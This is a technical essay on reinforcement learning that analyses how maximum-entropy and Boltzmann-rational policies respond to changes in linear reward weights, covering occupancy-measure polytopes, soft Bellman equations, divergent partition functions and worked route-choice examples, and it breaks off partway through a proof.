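# Whether entropy regularization and continuous control smooth the map from reward weights to behavior

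## The map from reward weights to behavior, and what smoothing it would mean

Reinforcement learning trains agents to act step by step in pursuit of a numerical reward. A designer who cares about several things usually scores each one separately and uses a weighted sum of the scores as the reward. An automated car might lose one point for each kilometre it drives and w points for each unit of collision risk, so its driving depends on w. The map from reward weights to behavior assigns to each choice of weights the behavior of an agent that maximizes the resulting reward.

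People who build such agents tend to explore this map by trial and error. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but they did not believe they could write down the weights. They wrote that in practice people often tweak the reward by hand until they get the behavior they want. After talking with engineers in industry and working with their own robots, they were convinced that the difficulty of specifying a reward by hand was a significant barrier to the wider use of reinforcement learning.

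Reward weights are easiest to tune when a small change in a weight causes a small change in behavior. But when an agent optimizes exactly over finitely many policies, its behavior stays the same over ranges of weights and then changes abruptly. Entropy regularization and continuous control could plausibly make this response smoother. Entropy regularization rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. In continuous control, the agent sets quantities such as a steering angle instead of picking from a list.

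### Linear rewards and feature expectations

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states. A policy assigns each state a probability distribution over actions, and a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

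Abbeel and Ng describe each state s by a vector of k features φ(s), each between 0 and 1, and set the reward to w · φ(s), the weighted sum of the features. The numbers in w form the weight vector. Because expectation is linear, the weights come out in front of the sum, and the expected return of a policy π is

w · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

The vector μ(π) contains the policy's k feature expectations, where each is the expected discounted total of one feature. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected return under every weight vector.

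Suppose a traveller can take two routes to a destination, with no discounting. The left route has length 10 and risk 4, and the right route has length 14 and risk 2. The return is −(length + w × risk), which is −(10 + 4w) on the left and −(14 + 2w) on the right, so the left route's return is higher by 4 − 2w. The hard-optimal policy, which maximizes expected return without regularization, goes left when w is below 2 and right when w is above 2. At w = 2, both routes return −18.

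### Corners, cells and walls

With |S| states and |A| actions, both finite, there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies, since each policy assigns one action to each state. Randomizing over these policies gives the points between their feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng give the simplest construction, a single coin flip at the start that decides which of two policies to follow throughout. If the coin picks π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, the mixture has feature expectations λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂), a point on the line segment between μ(π₁) and μ(π₂). In the route example, a fair coin gives an expected length of 12 and an expected risk of 3.

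The achievable set consists of all the points that some policy, possibly randomized, can reach. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe its shape using occupancy measures. An occupancy measure lists how often, with discounting, a policy takes each action in each state. The set of all occupancy measures is the convex hull of those belonging to deterministic policies, meaning the smallest convex set that contains them. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies, this set is a polytope, with flat faces and sharp corners. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that its corners are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. Feature expectations are linear in the occupancy measure, so the achievable set is a polytope too. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal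 Policies*, prove the equivalent statement for agents with several separate objectives.

Under this summary, some deterministic policies are not corners that a given family of weights can reach. Suppose the example also had a compromise route of length 13 and risk 3. It would be shorter than the right route and safer than the left one, but the traveller would not take it at any value of w, because the coin flip between left and right has the same expected risk and an expected length that is shorter by 1. Qiu and colleagues make the general point that if the agent may use only deterministic policies, some sensible trade-offs are not optimal under any linear weighting.

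Optimizing means finding the point of the achievable set that lies furthest in the direction w. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) states this as the condition that w is perpendicular to the set's boundary at the optimum. This is like sliding a flat sheet, perpendicular to w, outward until it is about to leave the set. For almost every direction, the sheet last touches the set at a corner, and tilting the sheet slightly does not change which corner it is.

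By definition, a corner has some weight vector c under which it scores higher than every other point. Since there are finitely many corners, it beats the next best one by some margin m > 0. If D is the largest distance between two corners, changing c by Δ changes the difference between any two corners' scores by at most |Δ|D. The same corner therefore stays optimal whenever |Δ| is less than m/D, which gives a ball of weights around c with the same optimum. *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same fact for the related polytope of value functions, where each corner is the maximizer on a cone of nonzero volume.

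Each comparison between a corner and a rival, w · μ₁ ≥ w · μ₂, cuts the space of weights along a plane through the origin, so the weights for which the corner is optimal form a cone. This cone is that behavior's cell, and the boundary between two cells, where both behaviors earn the same reward, is a wall. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, derive the inequalities for a general reward vector. A policy is optimal exactly when taking a different action once and then returning to the policy would not raise the value in any state. Their algorithm computes the boundaries of one region, crosses each to find the neighboring policy, and repeats until it has mapped the whole space.

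Cells differ greatly in size. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) plots the region of weights consistent with the optimal policy for several two-by-three grids, and finds a thin wedge for some layouts and a much larger region for others. These are toy worlds with two features, but they show that how far a designer can move a weight before the optimal policy changes depends on the environment.

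The route example fixes the weight on length, so it doesn't show that the cells are cones. If we write the return as a × length + b × risk, the example has a = −1 and b = −w. The left route has the higher return when 10a + 4b > 14a + 2b, which simplifies to b > 2a. The wall is the line b = 2a through the origin, and the two cells are the half-planes on either side of it. The weights (−1, −2), (−2, −4) and (−100, −200) all lie on the wall. Multiplying all weights by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking stays the same. Because only the direction of the weight vector matters, *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) places it on a sphere of radius 1. Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle between two rewards after removing the parts that no policy can affect, and the two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when that angle is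 zero. Rescaling the weights leaves behavior unchanged under hard choice, but not under soft choice at a fixed temperature.

On a wall, more than one point is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) states the general rule that the optimal occupancy measures form a face of the polytope, which may be a corner, an edge or something larger. At w = 2 that face is the segment from (10, 4) to (14, 2), so every random mixture of the two routes is optimal. An expected risk of 3 is therefore optimal for the traveller only at w = 2, where every other mixture earns the same reward. Qiu and colleagues count this as a loss of control, and propose a different way of combining objectives that can single out individual points on the face.

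### Optimal value changes gradually even where behavior does not

"Smooth" can refer to several mathematical properties of different strengths. A map is continuous if the change in its output can be made as small as one likes by making the change in its input small enough. It is also Lipschitz continuous if there is a fixed number L such that changing the input by d never changes the output by more than L × d. It is differentiable if it looks like a straight line when seen closely enough around any point, with no kinks. The square root of x, for x ≥ 0, is continuous but not Lipschitz, because its slope grows without bound as x approaches 0. The absolute value of x is Lipschitz with L = 1 but not differentiable, because it has a kink at 0.

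Optimal value, the return of the best policy, is Lipschitz in the reward. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, an analysis of why language models trained by reinforcement learning can change behavior abruptly, sets out the standard proof. Suppose two rewards differ by at most d in any state and action, and let G be the largest difference between the optimal values they produce. The value of an action consists of its immediate reward and γ times the best value available afterwards. The immediate part differs by at most d, the later part by at most γG. Hence G ≤ d + γG, which gives

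G ≤ d / (1 − γ).

The constant is 1/(1 − γ) because a reward difference of d at every step adds up to d/(1 − γ) under discounting. If the features lie between 0 and 1, as in Abbeel and Ng, the reward in any state changes by at most the sum of the absolute changes in the weights, so the optimal value is Lipschitz in w with the same constant, which is 100 for γ = 0.99. This bound is loose, but it holds on the walls between cells as well as inside them.

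In the route example, the optimal value is the higher of two straight lines, −(10 + 4w) and −(14 + 2w). The lines meet at w = 2, so the optimal value is continuous there, but its slope changes from −4 to −2. In general, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the optimal value as the maximum of a set of linear functions, one per policy. This maximum is continuous, convex and piecewise linear. With a single adjustable parameter, the pieces are intervals, and one policy is optimal throughout each interval, as *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) shows in a model of experiments run in stages.

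Inside a cell, the optimal value is w · μ with μ fixed, so its derivative with respect to the weights is μ, the feature expectations of the optimal behavior. This is why the slopes in the example are minus the risk of the route the traveller takes. It also means that the value has a kink exactly where the feature expectations jump. A plot of only the optimal policy's return shows a bend at the wall between cells, where the traveller has in fact changed routes.

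Xu proves that the action itself is discontinuous in the reward. He starts with a reward under which two actions tie in some state, raises the optimal value of one of them by a small ε, and uses the equation that links rewards to values to find the reward that would produce the raised value. This new reward differs from the old one by at most (1 + γ)ε and makes that action the only optimal one, so an arbitrarily small change in reward can switch the action. The jump remains even if ties are split evenly. With m tied actions, the action distribution still moves by (m − 1)/m in total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. For the two routes, the distance is one half, because each route has probability 1/2 at w = 2 and one of them has probability 1 just beside it.

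Xu's construction adjusts the reward freely in every state and action, but a designer who controls only k weights cannot. Two routes with identical features tie under every w, so changing the weights cannot separate them. Behavior is guaranteed to jump as w changes if the tied behaviors have different feature expectations, μ₁ and μ₂, because moving the weights in the direction μ₂ − μ₁ then favours the second behavior over the first, however small the step.

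### Flat regions and jumps

The map thus has two defects. It is flat within a cell, where changing w does not change behavior, and it jumps at a wall, where behavior changes abruptly. Both appear in a minimal example from *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024), where an agent on a line receives reward c times its position. The agent should go right for any positive c and left for any negative c, so a small change in c reverses the policy if it crosses zero and otherwise has no effect.

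*Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (Hidajat, 2026) applies this to an agent whose reward drifts over time. An agent that keeps its old policy loses nothing while the reward stays inside a cone, however far it moves, so the distance travelled is a poor measure of the difficulty. The agent starts to lose return only when the reward crosses a wall, and the loss is small at first. For example, a traveller who keeps to the left route at w = 2.1 gives up 0.2 on a best possible return of −18.2, although the risk run is 4 instead of 2. How fast the loss grows depends on where the two policies diverge. In a layered problem with H steps, where each wrong step reduces the return by the same amount m, Hidajat finds that a divergence forced at step h reduces it by (H − h + 1)m, so the loss is larger when the policies diverge earlier.

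Removing the jumps would not by itself remove the flat regions. Suppose the traveller went left with certainty up to w = 1, right with certainty from w = 3 on, and in between let the chance of going left fall in a straight line. That map is Lipschitz with constant ½ and has no jump anywhere, yet for most values of w it is as unresponsive as before. In the opposite case the traveller also chooses a speed, and driving slower lowers the risk. Raising w then slows the traveller down steadily on either route, which leaves no flat region, but at some weight the traveller still changes from the left route to the right one. (What continuous choices of this kind do to the corners of the achievable set depends on how its boundary curves.)

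Continuity alone cannot be the test, because a constant map is perfectly smooth. Xu also proves that the optimal action is a continuous function of the reward wherever it remains unique. With a finite list of actions, this theorem describes the flat regions, where the optimal action stays the same because it cannot change without jumping. The size of the Lipschitz constant also matters. If the chance of going left fell from 1 to 0 between w = 1.999 and w = 2.001, the map would be Lipschitz with constant 500, but a designer changing the weight in steps of 0.1 could not tell it from a jump.

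### Four outputs that might be smooth

"Behavior" can mean the action at a state, the distribution over trajectories (whole sequences of states and actions), the feature expectations, or the single path the agent executes. Under hard choice, all four jump at w = 2. If the traveller instead randomizes, and the chance p of going left falls gradually as w rises, the trajectory distribution and feature expectations also change gradually, but the traveller still takes one route or the other on any given run.

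| Output | w just below 2, hard choice | w just above 2, hard choice | If p falls gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action at the fork | left | right | action probabilities p and 1 − p change gradually |
| Distribution over trajectories | all on the left route | all on the right route | changes gradually |
| Feature expectations (length, risk) | (10, 4) | (14, 2) | (14 − 4p, 2 + 2p), changes gradually |
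| Path executed | left route | right route | one route or the other |

The fork is the only decision here, so the action probabilities and the trajectory distribution carry the same information. In longer problems, they can differ. Karwowski and colleagues note that an occupancy measure determines the policy only in states the agent visits. In a state the agent never reaches, the policy can jump without affecting trajectories. The trajectory distribution can also change by as much as the sum of the policy changes at the individual steps, so small changes in the policy may add up to a large change in trajectories over a thousand steps.

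Feature expectations are coarser still. If the distribution over trajectories changes gradually and the features are bounded, their expected totals change gradually too, but gradual change in the totals doesn't guarantee gradual change in the distribution. If the traveller had a third route through different streets, with the same length of 10 and risk of 4 as the left-hand route, all the left-hand traffic could suddenly switch to it without changing μ. Anyone who checks smoothness by plotting expected length and risk would miss the switch.

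With only two routes, the executed path cannot vary smoothly with the weight w. A continuous map from an interval of weights to a set of two separate points has to be constant, so the path either stays the same for every w or jumps. Randomizing changes only where the jump falls. Suppose the traveller draws a number u evenly between 0 and 1 and goes left if u is below p. For a fixed draw of u = 0.3, the path switches at the weight where p passes 0.3, and for u = 0.7 it switches at a lower weight. Over many trips, the share of traffic on each route changes gradually with w, although each trip follows a single route.

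## How Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy policies depend on the weights

A traveller whose chance of going left falls gradually with w must be choosing with some randomness. The usual model of such a choice is the Boltzmann distribution, which gives each option a probability proportional to exp(value/τ), where τ is a temperature. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied it to whole trajectories to predict taxi drivers' routes. Drivers are inconsistent, so there may be no useful weight vector that makes all their routes optimal. Ziebart and colleagues instead looked for a distribution over routes with the same feature expectations as the drivers' trips. Of the many distributions that meet this condition, they chose the one that spreads probability most evenly, as measured by the entropy −Σ P log P, and this is a Boltzmann distribution.

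### Finitely many trajectories

Suppose for now that every action has a certain outcome and that there are finitely many trajectories ξ, with feature totals φ(ξ). The agent follows ξ with probability

P(ξ) = exp(w · φ(ξ)/τ) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w · φ(ξ)/τ).

The partition function Z(w) is a sum over all trajectories. For the two routes, the chance of going left is p = 1 / (1 + exp((2w − 4)/τ)). With τ = 1, p is 0.88 at w = 1, 0.5 at w = 2 and 0.12 at w = 3.

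The function F(w) = τ log Z(w) determines how behavior depends on the weights. F(w) is the maximum of expected return plus τ times entropy over all distributions on trajectories. The Boltzmann distribution P attains this maximum, and any other distribution falls short by τ times its relative entropy to P, which is positive. P is therefore also the maximum-entropy policy.

To differentiate F, note that the derivative of log Z is the derivative of Z divided by Z, and that each exponential in Z brings down a factor φ(ξ)/τ. The two τs cancel, which leaves

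∇F(w) = Σ P(ξ) φ(ξ) = μ(w).

The gradient consists of the feature expectations, as it did for the hard-optimal value inside a cell. For the second derivative, write log P(ξ) as (w · φ(ξ) − F(w))/τ. Its gradient is (φ(ξ) − μ(w))/τ, so raising the weight on a feature makes a trajectory more probable exactly when the trajectory has more of that feature than the current average. Differentiating μ(w) = Σ P(ξ) φ(ξ) with this rule gives

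∇μ(w) = ∇²F(w) = Cov(φ)/τ,

where Cov(φ) is the covariance matrix of the feature totals under P. In the route example the variance of the risk is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 at w = 2. With τ = 1, expected risk therefore falls by 1 per unit of w at that point.

The covariance formula implies that μ(w) has no jumps. If D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two trajectories, the variance of the feature totals in any direction is at most D²/4, so μ(w) is Lipschitz with constant D²/(4τ).

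Entropy regularization also removes the flat regions. If the weights move in a direction d, then d · μ(w) rises at the rate Var(d · φ)/τ. Every trajectory has positive probability (some regularizers other than entropy do not guarantee this), so the variance is zero only if d · φ(ξ) is the same for all trajectories. Such a change adds the same amount to every return without changing the differences between them. For any other change, d · μ(w) keeps rising as long as the weights move in that direction. Two weight vectors therefore produce the same behavior only if they give the same differences in return between trajectories.

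"Not flat" is meant in the strict mathematical sense, so the slope can still be tiny. At w = 10 with τ = 1, the traveller goes left about once in nine million trips, and raising w further changes almost nothing a designer could observe. The temperature determines how far from a wall the response remains noticeable.

Soft choice also changes which points of the achievable set the agent can reach. A Boltzmann agent can reach any interior point but, unlike a hard-optimal agent, never a corner, because it always gives some probability to trajectories with other feature totals. The traveller has an expected risk of 3.5 at w ≈ 1.45, a value that hard choice allows only at w = 2. The traveller also sometimes takes the compromise route of length 13 and risk 3, which is never optimal. With τ = 1, the probability of taking this route peaks at about 16% at w = 2 and declines on either side.

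### Uncertain outcomes and the soft Bellman equation

When actions have uncertain outcomes, a Boltzmann distribution over whole trajectories can treat luck as if the agent partly controlled it. For stochastic environments, Ziebart and colleagues proposed an approximation that weights an action by the average exponential of the returns that may follow it, assuming that randomness has a limited effect on behavior. Suppose a traveller with τ = 1 chooses between a quiet road with a return of 0 and a gamble that returns 2 or −2 with equal probability. The average exponential is 1 for the quiet road and (e² + e⁻²)/2 ≈ 3.8 for the gamble, so the traveller gambles 79% of the time, even though both options have an expected return of 0.

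Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, solved this by using causal entropy, which adds up the entropy of each action given only the states and actions up to that moment. The agent therefore gets no bonus for randomness in the environment. It now averages over outcomes before it exponentiates, and the traveller takes each road half the time. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), developed the principle further and applied it to driving routes, pedestrian movement and multi-player games. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the method built on this principle the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of rewards from behavior.

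Bloem and Bambos (2014) extended causal entropy to discounted problems without a time limit. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write the discounted model with an explicit temperature. With a reward of w · φ(s, a), it is

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ), summed over actions a,

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ).

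Here V(s) is the maximum attainable sum of return and τ times entropy from state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a first. The first two lines form the soft Bellman equation. Replacing the log-sum-exp in the second line with a maximum gives the ordinary Bellman equation, which defines hard-optimal values.

Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, connect this equation to the polytope of occupancy measures. They add the entropy of the action given the state to the linear objective of hard optimization, prove that the problem remains convex, and obtain a soft Bellman equation as its dual. They work with average reward per step, but their argument also applies to discounted problems.

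The solution V is a smooth function of the weights w. The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation is infinitely differentiable in w and V, and changing V by at most x changes the right-hand side by at most γx. Since γ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, and the implicit function theorem guarantees that this solution is infinitely differentiable in w. The action probabilities and feature expectations are therefore infinitely differentiable in w too.

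To find how strongly behavior responds, let ψ(s, a) be the gradient of Q(s, a) with respect to w. Differentiating the soft Bellman equation once gives

ψ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ E[∇V(s′)], with ∇V(s) = Σ π(a|s) ψ(s, a).

So ψ(s, a) is the expected discounted total of features from taking a in s and following the soft policy afterwards. A second differentiation of V(s) produces two terms. The action probabilities at s change, which contributes the covariance of ψ(s, a) over actions, divided by τ. The values at the next state also change, which contributes γ times the expected second derivative there. Substituting the same expression for each later state gives

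∇μ(w) = (1/τ) E[ Σ γᵗ Cov(ψ(sₜ, a)) ],

where the sum runs over time steps t and each covariance is over the actions that the policy might take in sₜ. Without discounting and with certain outcomes, this equals the covariance of the feature totals over trajectories, as before. With uncertain outcomes it is smaller, because it leaves out variation that comes from the environment. If a state offers only one action and a coin flip then decides how much risk follows, the total risk varies from run to run, but no weight can influence the flip.

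Adding v(s) − γE[v(s′)] to the reward, for any function v of the state, leaves the soft policy unchanged. Over a trajectory, the expected additions cancel except for v at the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Cao and colleagues prove that, at a fixed temperature, no other change in reward preserves the soft policy. In a problem with n states, these changes form an n-dimensional family. A designer adjusting k weights can make such a change only if some weighted combination of the features has this form, and then relative returns don't change either.

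Smoothness helps in recovering rewards from behavior, because a hard-optimal policy shows only which cell the weights lie in, while a soft policy's probabilities change whenever relative returns change. Cao and colleagues show that, if the temperature is known, observing soft policies for the same reward under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant.

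### Soft policies with kinks

Researchers also use a simpler soft policy that is easy to confuse with this one. It picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/τ), where Q*(s, a) is the hard-optimal action value, the return from taking a and then acting optimally. Earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning used this model, and Ziebart and colleagues used it as a baseline. Only the current choice is soft, because Q* is calculated as if all later choices will be optimal.

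Suppose an agent can stop for a return of ½ or continue to a second fork, where one exit is worth w and the other 1 − w. The hard-optimal value of continuing is max(w, 1 − w), which has a kink at w = ½. With τ = 0.1, the Boltzmann-rational policy's probability of continuing falls at a rate of 2.5 per unit of w just below ½ and rises at the same rate just above it. For the maximum-entropy policy, the value of continuing is τ log(exp(w/τ) + exp((1 − w)/τ)), which is smooth, including at its minimum, w = ½.

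| w | Chance of continuing, hard-optimal action values | Chance of continuing, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The same happens in general because each Q*(s, a), like the optimal value, is piecewise linear in w. The Boltzmann-rational policy exponentiates and normalizes these values, so its action probabilities are Lipschitz in w but have kinks wherever the best later behavior changes. The trajectory distribution has these kinks too, and the feature expectations usually do. The maximum-entropy policy has no kinks because it uses a soft maximum at every later step as well as the current one.

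The simpler model can also leave an early decision unchanged over a range of weights. If stopping is worth w in the same example, stopping and continuing have the same hard-optimal value for every w above ½, so the agent continues with probability exactly ½. Its choice at the second fork still depends on w, so the trajectory distribution does too. Under maximum entropy, the first choice also depends on w, because the worse exit, worth 1 − w, still adds to the value of continuing.

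The two models also differ when w = ½ and stopping is worth ½, so that all three complete paths have the same return. The maximum-entropy policy gives each path a probability of one third. The Boltzmann-rational policy gives ½ to stopping and ¼ to each exit, because paths that share a first action must share its probability. Ziebart and colleagues criticize it for this, and add that its most probable path may not have the highest reward.

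They compared the models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using a road network of over 300,000 segments and 22 features for road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On 7,403 test trips, the most likely route under the maximum-entropy model matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.3% for the model with hard-optimal action values. The average log probability of the drivers' routes was also higher, at −6.85 compared with −7.91. The maximum-entropy model therefore predicted the drivers' routes better on both measures, but the models differ in how they split probability among branches as well as in smoothness, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much the kinks matter.

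An agent can also base its Boltzmann probabilities on the unregularized values of its own policy, which include the effects of its mistakes. This can bring back the jumps in behavior. Neu and colleagues connect this rule to A3C, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm whose entropy bonus ignores how changing the policy alters the states the agent visits. They point out that the rule can have several solutions for one reward. In their experiments, A3C ended at different solutions depending on its starting point and random noise.

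Waiting in a loop is enough to produce this. Suppose that at each step an agent can wait for a reward of w or leave for nothing, with γ = 0.99 and τ = 1. If it waits with probability q each time, waiting is worth w/(1 − 0.99q), so q has to satisfy

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−w/(1 − 0.99q))).

At w = 0.1 this has three solutions, at about 0.56, 0.987 and 0.99995, because waiting is more valuable the more reliably the agent will wait later. If w rises slowly and the agent updates its policy from the previous one each time, q follows the lowest solution until that solution disappears near w = 0.29, then jumps from about 0.79 to almost 1. The maximum-entropy policy for the same problem has one solution at every w, and its q rises smoothly from 0.967 at w = 0 to 0.99995 at w = 0.1. Choosing at random therefore doesn't guarantee a smooth response. The guarantee comes from optimizing a single objective that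 includes the entropy of later choices.

### The cones as the limit of large weights

Under soft choice, the length of the weight vector matters as well as its direction, because P depends on w and τ only through w/τ. Multiplying all the weights by c has the same effect on behavior as dividing the temperature by c, so doubling every weight makes the agent's choices less random.

Scaling up the weights recovers the cells in the limit. Take a weight vector w inside a cell, where the best trajectory earns at least m > 0 more reward than any trajectory with different feature totals. At weights cw, the best trajectory is at least exp(cm/τ) times as probable as each of those others. As c grows, their combined probability falls to zero and the feature expectations approach the corner that is hard-optimal for w. If several trajectories share the best feature totals, they split the probability equally.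 Cao and colleagues describe the equivalent limit for soft policies, in which the problem becomes ordinary hard optimization as the temperature goes to zero.

The route example, with weights −c on length and −cw on risk and with τ = 1, gives these chances of going left:

| Direction | c = 0.1 | c = 1 | c = 10 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1, inside the left cell | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
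| w = 1.9, inside the left cell near the wall | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| w = 2, on the wall | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| w = 3, inside the right cell | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every column is a smooth function of the direction w, but the columns approach a function that jumps at w = 2. The traveller chooses each route half the time on the wall, however large the weights become. Near the origin the returns hardly differ, so the traveller chooses almost at random whatever the direction of the weights. The cones therefore still appear in the soft map, far from the origin. The Lipschitz constant D²/(4τ) has to grow without limit as τ approaches 0, because otherwise the limiting map could not jump.

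### When the sum over trajectories diverges

The results for undiscounted problems assumed finitely many trajectories. If an agent can repeat a cycle of states any number of times before it finishes, there are infinitely many trajectories, and Z(w) may be infinite for some weights.

The simplest case is a state with an exit worth 0 and a loop back to itself that costs c. Going round n times before leaving has a return of −nc, so Z is a geometric series:

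Z = 1 + exp(−c/τ) + exp(−2c/τ) + … = 1 / (1 − exp(−c/τ)), provided that c > 0.

The average number of loops is 1/(exp(c/τ) − 1), which is about 0.6 when c equals τ, 9.5 when c is a tenth of τ, and 99.5 when c is a hundredth of τ. The average is differentiable in c for c > 0, but its slope grows without bound as c approaches 0, so no single Lipschitz constant covers the whole range. At c = 0 every number of loops earns the same return, and no probability distribution can be uniform over infinitely many loop counts. A hard-optimal agent leaves immediately for any positive c and is indifferent at c = 0, so in this example the sum diverges exactly where the hard-optimal agent's behavior changes.

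If a state has two different loops, each with reward −c, the sum diverges even for some positive values of c. There are 2ⁿ ways to go round n times, so Z is the sum of 2ⁿ exp(−nc/τ), which is finite only if c is greater than τ log 2, or about 0.69τ. At c = 0.5τ, a hard-optimal agent still leaves immediately, but no maximum-entropy policy exists. Choosing at random between the loops earns an entropy bonus of τ log 2 per step, which is more than the 0.5τ lost per loop, so looping for longer always increases the objective.

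Ziebart and colleagues warned that the partition function can diverge even when every state has a negative reward. *Softstar* (Monfort, Lake and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes this failure from the one caused by a cycle with negative cost, where even a hard-optimal planner never finishes. With soft choice, the partition function can diverge even though the most likely plan is finite, because the number of longer plans grows faster than their probabilities shrink.

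Transport researchers use the same model for route choice, calling it recursive logit, and have a general test for whether its sum over paths converges. The test uses a matrix M whose rows and columns are the states and whose entries are exp(reward/τ) for each road link. Successive powers of M give the contributions of longer and longer paths. *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models* (2022) explains that the sum of these contributions is finite when the spectral radius of M, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) shows that the values then follow from a system of linear equations. Since the entries of M depend on the reward weights, adjusting the weights can move the model from a region where the soft policy varies smoothly into one where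 it does not exist.

For some specifications, a recursive logit model has no solution even on a very small network. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) gives an example in which a state s₀ has two-way links to s₁ and s₂, which both lead on to the destination. If every link costs c, each round trip from s₀ costs 2c, so the condition for two loops becomes 2c > τ log 2, or c > 0.35τ. Multiplying all the weights by a large enough number restores convergence in such a network because it raises the cost of every cycle without changing the entropy bonus.

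Restricting the trajectories can also restore it. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their taxi model to a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which made the computation faster and limited the role of cycles. Tran, Mai and Hoang (2025), in *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis*, exclude paths that break a limit such as a travel-time deadline. They add the amount of the limit already used to the state, and prove that their method has a unique solution when costs are positive and discrete. If every link takes at least a minute and the deadline is an hour away, only finitely many paths remain, and the expected features are again smooth in the weights.

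Discounting also guarantees a solution for every weight vector, but the solution may be far from what the designer wants. If a state has two loops, each with a reward of −0.5, then with τ = 1 and γ = 0.99 the soft Bellman equation puts that state's value at about 19.3. The probability of leaving at any step is exp(−19.3), or about four in a billion, whereas the hard-optimal policy leaves at once.

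## Where the softened boundary lies and how wide it is

A designer who adjusts a weight in steps of 0.1 will see a gradual response only if the change in behavior is spread over several steps. In the route example, the chance of going left is 90% when (2w − 4)/τ = −log 9 and 10% when it equals log 9. Solving for w gives 2 − 1.1τ and 2 + 1.1τ, so the change happens over a band of width 2.2τ. At τ = 1, the band runs from 0.90 to 3.10. At τ = 0.01, it runs from 1.989 to 2.011, a width of 0.022, so a step of 0.1 can skip it entirely.

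The same calculation works for any two trajectories. If they differ by δ in some feature, raising that feature's weight by 1 changes the difference between their returns by δ, and the band has width

2τ log 9 / δ ≈ 4.4τ/δ.

The two routes differ in risk by δ = 2, so the band is 2.2τ wide. The limits of 90% and 10% are a convention, and a band from 99% to 1% would be 9.2τ/δ wide. At a given temperature, the band is narrower the more the behaviors' features differ.

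### Longer horizons

Because δ is the difference over the whole trajectory, it grows when one decision has lasting consequences. If the fork commits the traveller to one side of a river for H stages, each with the lengths and risks of the original routes, the two sides differ in risk by 2H and the band shrinks to 2.2τ/H. With 100 stages and τ = 1, the band is as narrow as it is for a single stage at τ = 0.01. With discounting, a difference of δ at every step adds up to δ/(1 − γ), so the band has width 4.4τ(1 − γ)/δ. At γ = 0.99, the band is a hundred times narrower than it would be if the difference lasted one step.

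If the traveller can choose again at every stage, each fork keeps a band of width 2.2τ, and the expected risk per stage changes as gradually with w as it does for one fork. The distribution over whole trajectories is more sensitive. At τ = 1, raising w from 2 to 2.2 lowers the chance of going left at each fork from 50% to 40%, a total variation distance of 0.10. Over 100 forks, the average number of left turns falls from 50 to about 40, with a standard deviation of about 5 at both weights. The total variation distance between the two trajectory distributions is about 0.68.

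### A bound on how fast the policy can change

Xu proves a general limit on the response of a maximum-entropy policy. If two rewards differ by at most d in any state and action, their soft policies π₁ and π₂ satisfy, in every state s,

TV(π₁(·|s), π₂(·|s)) ≤ d / (2τ(1 − γ)),

where TV is the total variation distance.

The proof starts with G, the largest difference between the two sets of soft action values. Changing action values by at most G changes their log-sum-exp by at most G, as it does their maximum, so G ≤ d/(1 − γ), the same bound as for hard-optimal values.

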